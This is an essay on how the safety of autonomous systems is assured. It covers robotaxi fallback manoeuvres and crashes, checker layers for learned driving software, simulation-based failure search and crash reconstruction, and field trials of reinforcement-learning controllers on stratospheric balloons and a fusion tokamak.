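When an automated car can't continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible.

Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes, but another vehicle may hit the car, or the car may block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must be able to steer and detect what is around it. Continuing slowly can get the car out of a tunnel or away from a junction, but almost all of its systems must still work.

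A serious fault can therefore leave the car with only the first option, unless it has spare equipment. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has duplicated the steering and braking in its vehicle. It also has two batteries, and EVMagz reports that if one fails, the vehicle can pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors. Engineers call such a design fail-operational because it keeps working after a fault, whereas a fail-safe design shuts down or limits what the system can do. According to the company's own account in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox tests both kinds of response by deliberately introducing faults into its software and hardware, including sensors and computers.

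A car can also request help from people. According to *Sharing our safety framework* (2020), Waymo's remote staff can confirm what the car has detected and give it more information, but the car does all the driving. Zoox's remote staff can suggest or approve a route, but they don't steer either. This avoids the danger of somebody driving over a poor mobile connection, but the car has to detect that it needs help and wait for the answer.

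### When pulling over caused harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | Pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 ft ahead |
| −0.41 s | Collision checker predicts a collision |
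| −0.25 s | Robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | Robotaxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | Robotaxi stops for good |

The car's collision checker reacted too late. If the car had braked 0.78 seconds before impact, it would have missed the pedestrian. When the checker predicted the collision, the car was about 3.5 m from the point of impact, and it slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her.

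The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software made the car either pull over or stay put, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 ft at up to 7.7 mph.

The car did not need to move because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but its software had not registered this, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 ft, but the pedestrian's body caused a wheel to slip. The car detected the slip and stopped, still without detecting that somebody was underneath. A basic check on the car's own movement limited the harm after its perception had failed.

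The investigators found that the Cruise car's hardware and software had worked as designed, so duplicated brakes or computers would not have helped. Without the pull-over manoeuvre, the car would still have hit the pedestrian and run over her, but it would not have dragged her. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its engineers could easily have driven a million test miles without seeing such a collision. Faults in many fallback manoeuvres are hard to find by driving in traffic because cars rarely use the manoeuvres there, so engineers have to test them deliberately.

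Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving again. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to get stopped cars off the road quickly.

Zoox vehicles had the same underlying danger as Cruise's. In May 2025, Zoox recalled its software because a stopped vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff. That system can't help if somebody falls beside the vehicle without touching it.

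### When many cars stopped at once

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped where they were, while others pulled over and turned on their hazard lights, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that so many requests arrived at once that they created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The company paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

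Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute, which is enough if 15 arrive each minute. If a power cut doubles the arrivals to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The waiting cars can block the streets even though each one has followed a cautious rule.

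A safety argument that considers only one car at a time would miss the risk of many cars stopping at once. A single stopped car can be a small risk because other traffic can drive around it, but the risk is greater when hundreds stop for the same reason and emergency vehicles need the road. Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

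Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. With fewer requests, the safety argument at these junctions depends more on the car's own decisions. That may well be the better choice, because a check that takes 15 minutes is not much use at a junction, but it requires stronger evidence that the cars can cross without help.

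### Other companies' checks

Zoox gives the clearest description of an independent check. Its collision checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe, and it can intervene if the trajectory is unsafe. The checker also has learned components. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) mentions a combination of geometric algorithms and deep learning.

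A fallback system with separate perception should help if the main system fails to detect an obstacle, but not necessarily if both systems see a car and misjudge where it will go. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* says that above 40 mph the software could be too confident in its prediction of another vehicle's behaviour.

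A collision check may also miss dangers that are not obstacles. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 after one of them failed to detect thick smoke from a fire in Las Vegas and drove into the area where the fire was still burning. A check that looks only for objects in the car's path could approve such a trajectory.

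*Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024), by the company's chief executive, describes how Aurora combines learned driving with fixed rules. The truck learns from expert drivers how to merge or respond when another vehicle cuts in, while engineers write rules such as stopping at red lights directly into the software. Engineers can therefore check that the software responds correctly to a detected red light. As with RSS, this check doesn't cover whether the truck's perception system detects the light. Torc, which also develops self-driving trucks, similarly puts rule-based guardrails around software trained with reinforcement learning.

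Nvidia runs an end-to-end learned system and a conventional driving stack in parallel. Nvidia's *Self-Driving Safety Report* says that other manufacturers can buy selected parts or the whole development pipeline. A manufacturer that bought only the learned part would have to supply its own check.

### Does an end-to-end network need a separate check?

In a pure end-to-end system, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems and say the systems are capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

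Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't hit "refresh" after a mistake. He said pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety standard at the company's scale. Aurora has also built and tested such systems. Urmson warned that their developers would keep adding patches, for example to make a car stop fully at stop signs when the people it learned from often roll through. He predicted that systems sold as end-to-end would turn out not to be purely end-to-end.

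Waymo and Aurora have a commercial interest in this argument. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its head start. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads part of the August post as an attack on Tesla. Axios summarises what Tesla and Wayve say their systems can do but includes no other reply from them.

There is still a good case for their approach, and part of it comes from Waymo. The company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger networks because it wanted data, "rather than brittle human priors", to determine what matters. A hand-written check can be one of those brittle priors. For example, it might stop a car from crossing a solid line to get around a crashed lorry because nobody had written an exception. Unnecessary interventions can also hurt people. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test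 Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking has injured test drivers at both companies, though a checker may not have caused the braking.

The two sides' approaches are more similar than their slogans imply. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, but the model outputs an explicit list of objects and a proposed trajectory that another system can check. If a network outputs only the next steering command, a checker has no information about where the car is meant to be two seconds later, so it must assume the worst case or make its own prediction. An end-to-end network that outputs a trajectory avoids this problem, and a checker with its own perception could evaluate that trajectory.

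How much safety the checker adds depends on whether its mistakes differ from the network's. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in 100 of these. If the errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every 10 million miles. If half of the dangerous proposals come from scenes that both systems misread, one gets through about every 200,000 miles, which is only about half as often as with no checker.

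Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but this result covers the learned driver and the validation layer together. To separate their effects, Waymo could count the trajectories the layer rejected and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed each one. Its published descriptions of the layer don't include these figures.

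## Simulation tests and the search for failures

A driverless car may have to swerve for a child only once in millions of miles, and testing this with a real child would be too dangerous. Engineers can simulate the same emergency thousands of times, with small changes, without risking anyone's safety. Much of the evidence about how driverless cars handle emergencies therefore comes from simulation.

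### From a requirement to a score

A simulation test usually has five steps:

1. Engineers write the requirement so that a computer can check it, for example "always keep at least 2 m away from the cyclist".
2. They describe a scenario and list what can vary in it, such as the cyclist's speed and how far the cyclist swerves.
3. They pick values and run the closed loop in the simulator.
4. They score the run by how close it came to breaking the requirement.
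5. They use the score to choose new values and look for a worse run.

The score in step 4 is called the margin. If dₜ is the distance to the cyclist at time t, the margin for this requirement is the smallest value of dₜ − 2 during the run. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist, and the simulator records the distance in metres every half-second:

| Time | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
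| Small swerve | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Larger swerve | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

With the small swerve, the margin is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 m, so the car passes. With the larger one, it is −0.1 m, so the car fails. The narrow margin in the first run is a good reason to try a larger swerve next. A pass/fail result alone would not distinguish that run from one in which the car stayed 10 m away.

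### Four ways to search

| Method | How it picks runs | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws conditions as often as they occur in reality | How often the controller fails |
| Falsification | Changes the conditions to shrink the margin | Whether it can fail, and how badly |
| Adaptive stress testing | Looks for failures and favours likely ones | A likely way for it to fail |
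| Importance sampling | Makes dangerous conditions common, then corrects for this | How often it fails, from fewer runs |

Random sampling is the easiest to interpret, but it needs a huge number of runs. If a controller fails once in a million runs on average, the chance that a million independent runs contain no failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. Three million runs would reduce this to 5 per cent.

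Falsification treats the search for failures as an optimisation problem. One common method, simulated annealing, mostly moves towards runs with smaller margins but sometimes accepts a larger one to avoid getting stuck. This works well when the margin shrinks gradually. But if a car fails to recognise cyclists in one particular jacket, the margin may drop from 3 m to below zero, with no intermediate values to guide the search.

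Falsification can also find failures that hardly matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a collision that no controller could avoid. To find the most likely failures instead, they used reinforcement learning to train a tester that controls the surroundings.

At each step, the tester chooses a disturbance x, such as a turn by the other aircraft, and receives a reward of log p(x), where p(x) measures how likely that disturbance is. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest total reward. For example, one violent manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9.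 Three milder ones with a probability of 0.2 each give −4.8 in total, because their joint probability is 0.008. If both sequences end in a collision, the milder one has the higher total reward because it is eight times as likely.

### Stress tests of ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. The tester learned by trial and error, while ACAS X used its optimised table. The FAA supplied the system as a compiled program that hid its internal workings, so the tester controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the team could replay any failure it found.

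The tester found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate two-aircraft comparison, random sampling found none when given the same computing time as the tester. The team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the tester made the pilots fly as awkwardly as it could, so the 18 and 25 per cent are not failure rates.

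The failures were more useful than the counts. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so following the advice brought them closer together. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received the same advice and gained no vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

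The team also ran ACAS X and the older TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X was safer overall, but it tends to alert later to avoid unnecessary warnings, and this sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast.

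### Making rare failures common

Suppose a driverless car fails only when the car ahead brakes hard and a sensor drops out in the same run. The two events are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, so the car fails about once in a million runs. Engineers then change the simulator so that each event happens in one run out of three. The car now fails in about one run out of nine, or about 100 times in 900 runs.

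To correct for the change, they give each failure a weight equal to its real probability P divided by its probability q in the altered simulator:

w = P/q = (0.001 × 0.001) / (1/3 × 1/3) = 0.000009

The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.000009 / 900, or one in a million. The standard error is about 9 per cent of the estimate. Random sampling would need roughly 110 million runs for the same precision.

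This example is easy because the engineers already know what causes the failure. Katz and colleagues say that choosing good altered probabilities can be difficult, and describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts them over several rounds. If low sun also makes the car fail and the altered simulator never produces it, the estimate will leave those failures out. The engineers' estimates of the real probabilities also have to be right. If drivers brake hard twice as often as the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, however many simulations the engineers run.

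Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to choose the altered probabilities. Most simulated drivers behaved as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them could make a dangerous move. Crashes are so rare that almost none of the training data was informative about them, so the team discarded more than 99 per cent of the time steps and trained only on those in which a crash could soon happen.

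On a simulated 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 tests in altered traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in about one in 310 of the altered tests and one in 6.3 million of the ordinary ones. After reweighting, the two rates agreed.

The team then tested a real Lincoln running open-source driving software on two tracks, surrounded by cars that existed only in the simulator. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. These tests varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather. Because the other cars were virtual, the tests also couldn't establish whether the Lincoln's sensors would detect real ones.

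### When the search finds nothing

If n random runs contain no failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three million runs without a failure therefore support a rate below one in a million, provided that conditions occur as often in the simulator as they do in reality.

A directed search that finds no failure doesn't give a limit of this kind. The search may have missed a narrow group of failures or stopped just before finding one. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was possible in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where their tester found none. Random runs can also miss whole types of failure, as they did with the neural version of ACAS Xu. A simulation can use a much more detailed model than a proof can, but it covers only the cases it runs.

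### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Waymo has tested its software on reconstructions of real crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed those with usable records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results or for what purpose.

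Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result. The other driver never braked or swerved to avoid the crash, which usually made the test harder than reality. After they excluded some cases, such as those involving motorcycles, lorries or speed limits above 45 mph, 72 crashes and 91 simulations remained.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
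|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the car.

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the software often only had to stop at a red light or stay in its lane. Software that failed in 5 per cent of such cases would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all 52. The cases also come from records of human drivers' crashes before 2018, which couldn't include a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian while pulling over, or hundreds of robotaxis waiting at dark traffic lights.

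Many of the original drivers were impaired, so they are a poor standard of comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues followed up in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022) with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. They call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", and acknowledge that no real person drives this consistently. They tested the model on the 16 cases in which Waymo's software had needed to brake or steer urgently.

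Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while the model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent. The difference of two crashes is small, although the software had the lower injury risk in every case. The model started each case with the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison measures only the emergency response. A human driver might have approached the danger faster.

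Waymo also uses NIEON to set a pass mark before it starts driverless service in a new area. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group of similar scenarios. Before the company expanded from Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its test vehicles recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in Chandler. The team added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

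Emergencies are extremely rare during test drives, so Waymo relies on simulation tests for much of its evidence about them when it removes the safety driver. This evidence does not formally guarantee safety. Passing the tests depends on how the system compares with a model of a good human driver.

### Why recorded traffic is not enough

The simplest way to test new driving software is to replay a recorded trip with the new version in control, but the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the new version does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind keeps its old speed and drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide a mistake. If a driver in the recording braked to let the old version merge, that driver will brake again even if the new version cuts in without signalling.

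In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to what the car does. Waymo said in August 2026 that it needs closed-loop simulation to study complex interactions, and that replay alone is insufficient. But this kind of simulation requires a model of how people respond. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, an aggressive controller will look safe.

This modelling can affect road data too. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. In the later NIEON study, Scanlon and colleagues report 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles for 2019, of which 18 actually happened and 29 only in simulation. More than half of the contacts counted therefore depend on assumptions about how everyone involved would have behaved.

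Webb, Smith and colleagues conclude in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor road driving is enough by itself. Simulation can cover far more situations, but road driving is more credible because the software is controlling a real car.

### Checking the simulator

Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software. Soft dummies stand in for pedestrians and cyclists, and the car keeps driving itself even if it is about to hit one. Kusano and colleagues require the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at any given moment, as it would be if it braked later.

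The simulator's errors should therefore make the software look worse than it is. But the two collision totals could match even if the simulator were wrong about individual scenarios, as long as the errors cancelled out. The track tests also can't cover collisions between vehicles, which are too dangerous to stage.

The simulator also has to reproduce delays in the car's computers. It doesn't run in real time, so without these delays the software would have more time to compute than it does on the road. Waymo sets the delay for each part of the software at a length exceeded only 5 per cent of the time in real driving.

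Newer simulators are learned, which makes them more flexible but harder to check. In December 2025, Waymo described one that generates camera images and lidar readings from a simplified description of a scene. Engineers can use a text prompt to change the weather or time of day on a recorded street. This helps them test conditions they have rarely recorded, but it also means they have little real data to compare with the result. A generated snowstorm could look convincing to a person and still have the wrong lidar reflections.

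Waymo also trains its driving software in the simulator, as other engineers have done with controllers for balloons and fusion plasmas. The software could learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator, and tests in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

Simulation now produces far too much driving for people to review. By August 2026, Waymo's automated Critic was examining tens of billions of simulated miles, as well as the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week. It checks for unsafe or illegal driving and for lesser faults such as uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software risks evaluating its own performance.

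That risk remains even when the critic is a separate program. Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, a large network that it adapts to each task. If that model poorly represents people lying on the road, the car may fail to recognise one, the simulator may rarely generate one, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo could measure part of this risk by giving the Critic drives that people have already judged, but its two posts don't include an error rate.

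### Who chooses the scenarios?

A developer could make its software look safe by testing it only on scenarios it handles well. Waymo's reconstructed crashes reduce this problem because the company started with every fatal crash in one city over ten years and published its reasons for leaving some out. However, Waymo still chose the city and decided which crashes to exclude.

Waymo draws its wider set of tests from government crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers and events from its own road tests. Kusano and colleagues also check that each group of scenarios can distinguish good driving from poor. They change the response time of the NIEON model, and if its collision rate barely changes, they add more scenarios. They do this without looking at how Waymo's software performed, so they can't use the check to pick scenarios that favour the software. The software has to pass in each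 group separately, so good results with cars can't make up for poor results with cyclists.

Outsiders still can't repeat the tests, because Webb and colleagues describe the specific scenarios and metrics as proprietary. Shared collections could help, and the Safety Pool Initiative is building a database that lets organisations exchange scenarios and test against them.

Automated search is another way to take the choice of tests away from the developer. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X for the FAA without access to its source code, using software that selected the manoeuvres. A regulator could test driving software the same way if the developer supplied a compiled copy. The regulator would also need a simulator it had reason to trust, and today the most detailed ones belong to the developers.

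## Field trials on balloons and a fusion experiment

A policy trained in simulation still has to work on real hardware, where any mistake in the simulator can matter. Engineers have taken neural network policies trained by RL from simulation to two real systems that are expensive to damage. One was a fleet of high-altitude balloons run by Loon, a sister company of Google that provided mobile phone coverage from the stratosphere. The other is TCV, a fusion experiment in Lausanne, Switzerland. The developers published no formal guarantee for either policy.

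### Steering by changing altitude

A Loon balloon was the size of a tennis court and floated about 20 km up. Most had no propeller, so to go somewhere they had to rise or sink until they found a wind blowing the right way. A balloon sank by pumping in air, which made it heavier, and rose by letting the air out. Sinking used a lot of energy and rising almost none, according to the documentation of Google's Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator based on Loon's balloons. Crossing the whole altitude range took two to four hours, according to *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021), the company's own engineering account.

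The task, called station-keeping, was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. A balloon can measure the wind only where it is, and forecasts for the stratosphere are poor. Loon's best forecast had an average error of about 4.5 m/s for current winds and 7 m/s for winds ten days ahead. A steady error of 4.5 m/s would carry a balloon almost 49 km from its predicted position in three hours. Loon blended the forecasts with its balloons' measurements, which reduced the error for current winds by more than 75 per cent.

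Energy was also scarce at night. Greaves and Castro note in *The Balloon Learning Environment* (2022) that a balloon using too much power in the evening can hardly manoeuvre before dawn.

Loon's earlier controller, StationSeeker, followed a rule that engineers could read. Leaving out some smaller terms, it gave each altitude a score

V = k(1 − C) + C × G

where C is the confidence in the wind estimate, G is how useful that wind looks, and k is the value of exploring. Suppose k is 0.5. A well-measured wind with a G of 0.4 scores 0.4, while an altitude with no measurements scores 0.5, so the balloon goes exploring. If G were 0.6, it would stay with the wind it knows.

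### Training with wrong forecasts

Bellemare and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, replaced this rule with a network that chooses whether to rise, sink or stay. They trained it with a form of Q-learning, in which the network predicts the future reward Q of each command a in each state s. After each simulated step, training moves the prediction towards

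r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Loon's version predicted a range of possible outcomes for each command instead of only the average.

The network trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Loon's simulations used historical wind estimates as the forecast and added random variation to produce the "actual" winds, because without this variation every forecast would have been perfect and the network would have learned to rely on them. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) also describes the added noise as a way to prepare the controller for a range of conditions.

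### Trials over Peru and the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon over Peru with an early learned controller and another nearby with StationSeeker, its older controller. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout and that neither balloon needed human help. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had spent years tuning StationSeeker. Because each controller flew only one balloon, the difference in distance could have been luck.

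A 39-day trial over the equatorial Pacific was more convincing. A newer learned controller flew balloons for nearly 3,000 hours in total, with about three in the air at a time on average. The team chose a place where the older system, StationSeeker, worked very well, which made the comparison a hard test. The learned controller kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more of the time and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, drift past it and have to turn back. The learned controller moved more slowly and let its balloons stay anywhere within the 50 km range.

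The trial covered one region for less than six weeks, but Loon soon used learned controllers in its normal operations, where Candido reports improvements "on almost every axis."

### The limits outside the balloon's policy

The learned policy ran in data centres on the ground and sent altitude commands by satellite. A message and its reply could take several minutes, so anything urgent had to happen on the balloon. Candido mentions a "safety assurance layer" around the network but doesn't explain how it worked. Alexander and colleagues describe the surrounding safeguards in much more detail.

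The balloon's own electronics held the last commanded altitude, limited the internal pressure, and enforced a minimum battery charge. Steering and phone service had the lowest priority for power, while the satellite link and the system for ending the flight had the highest. If the balloon lost contact for a set time, such as three hours, it began to descend automatically, and it could first move away from densely populated areas. As a rule, Loon did not update this onboard software after launch, so a new steering policy on the ground left it unchanged.

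Spring-loaded cutters ended a flight by opening holes in the top of the balloon to let the gas out. In the later design, the balloon and its equipment separated about 3,000 m above the ground, below the usual airliner routes, and each came down on its own parachute.

The controllers that Loon used in service had learned to avoid storms and restricted airspace, but other software also simulated each balloon's possible paths. If a balloon was likely to enter a no-fly zone, this software took over from the controller and steered the balloon to a place where the chance of entering one after 12 hours was below 10 per cent. This safeguard was weaker than the pressure limit because it relied on wind forecasts, and Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't guarantee that balloons stayed out.

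Flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock. More than 90 balloons could be in the air at once, and no engineer was assigned to a particular balloon. Software flagged problems such as low power, and an engineer on duty took responsibility for each problem. Engineers could change a balloon's task, give it a different steering controller or command an altitude directly. This let a small team supervise many balloons, but the engineers depended on the software to detect problems.

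Loon also separated the safety equipment from the phone equipment. Software updates permanently disabled the phone equipment on two balloons out of hundreds. The flight electronics kept working, and both balloons landed normally.

### What the flight hours can support

At worst, a balloon failure could harm people on the ground or in another aircraft. In October 2025, a United Airlines flight hit a balloon from another company, WindBorne, and diverted to Salt Lake City. According to WindBorne's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company knows of no serious injuries. WindBorne's balloons no longer float level between 30,000 and 40,000 ft, where most airliners cruise. Loon's balloons floated well above this range but had to pass through it after launch and before landing.

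The Pacific trial provides good evidence that the learned controller could keep station, but much less evidence about the risk of rare accidents. Even if all 3,000 hours were free of serious accidents, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000 hours. Alexander and colleagues cite a target of 1.5 fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours for aircraft on parallel routes, though they consider such targets a poor fit for aircraft without passengers.

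Loon's fleet flew more than 1.9 million hours. If there were no fatal accidents in that time, the record would support a fatal accident rate below about 1.6 per million hours, a limit roughly 100 times the target. The learned controller first flew at around the time the fleet passed one million hours, so about half of the record comes from older controllers.

Loon learned from the Pacific trial whether the learned controller was better than StationSeeker. The onboard limits, the cutters and the engineers protected people, and would have done so just as well without the trial. The trial alone would have been a poor reason to let a neural network manage the battery of a balloon over a city.

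Loon closed in 2021 because it couldn't find a viable business, which ended the chance of a long service record. A year later, Google released the Balloon Learning Environment with the Pacific controller and StationSeeker, so other researchers could repeat the comparison in simulation.

### Shaping a plasma with 19 coils

TCV is a tokamak, which Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes as a doughnut-shaped vacuum surrounded by magnetic coils. The magnetic field keeps the walls clear of plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Physicists use TCV to study how the plasma's shape affects its stability and how well it keeps its heat.

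A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable. If it moves slightly up or down, the movement grows. In TCV's most demanding learned-control experiment, the growth rate was about 1,400 per second, so that a small displacement z₀ would grow as

z(t) = z₀e^(1400t)

Without correction, a displacement of 1 mm would grow to 10 cm in about 3.3 milliseconds, which is too fast for an operator to intervene with a stop button.

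Engineers normally use several controllers for this job, each responsible for a quantity such as the plasma's height or current, and they have to redesign much of the control system for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) instead used one network to set the voltages of all 19 coils. It reads 34 magnetic loops, 38 magnetic probes and the coil currents, and updates the voltages 10,000 times a second.

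Each cycle lasts 100 microseconds, and the network has only half of that to compute its commands. The team therefore kept the network small, with about 266,000 parameters. During training, a much larger network, called the critic, estimated how good those commands were. The critic never ran on TCV, so it didn't have to be fast.

### Penalties and random variation in training

The team trained the policy using up to 5,000 parallel copies of a plasma simulator, which usually took one to three days. The team then ran the policy on TCV without further adjustment.

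The simulator included the delays and noise of the real sensors and the errors of the power supplies. At the start of each run, it also picked random values for the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and internal current distribution, within ranges taken from past experiments. The policy never received these values, so it had to learn commands that worked across the full ranges. This technique, called domain randomisation, helps only if the real plasma lies within those ranges or behaves much like the plasmas in them.

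Degrave and colleagues also knew that their simulator modelled some conditions poorly. If the policy entered one of these conditions, or broke a limit such as the maximum coil current, the run could end with a large penalty. A perfect one-second run earned 100 points, so a run that ended after 0.3 seconds could earn at most 30, minus the penalty. The policy learned to avoid these conditions.

The same approach solved a problem with the power supplies, which could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction. The team gave lower rewards for currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage during the change.

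These penalties affect only what the policy learns. Once training ends, they can't stop it from giving a bad command in a situation it never encountered in the simulator. A current limit built into a power supply or an interlock that ends the experiment would still work in that situation.

### Results in real plasmas

TCV's ordinary controller formed the plasma at the start of each experiment, called a discharge. In the basic test, the learned policy took over after 0.087 seconds. It raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA), stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and then reduced the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in which large deviations count more than small ones.

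| Experiment | Error in current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity", with the usual D shape reversed | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

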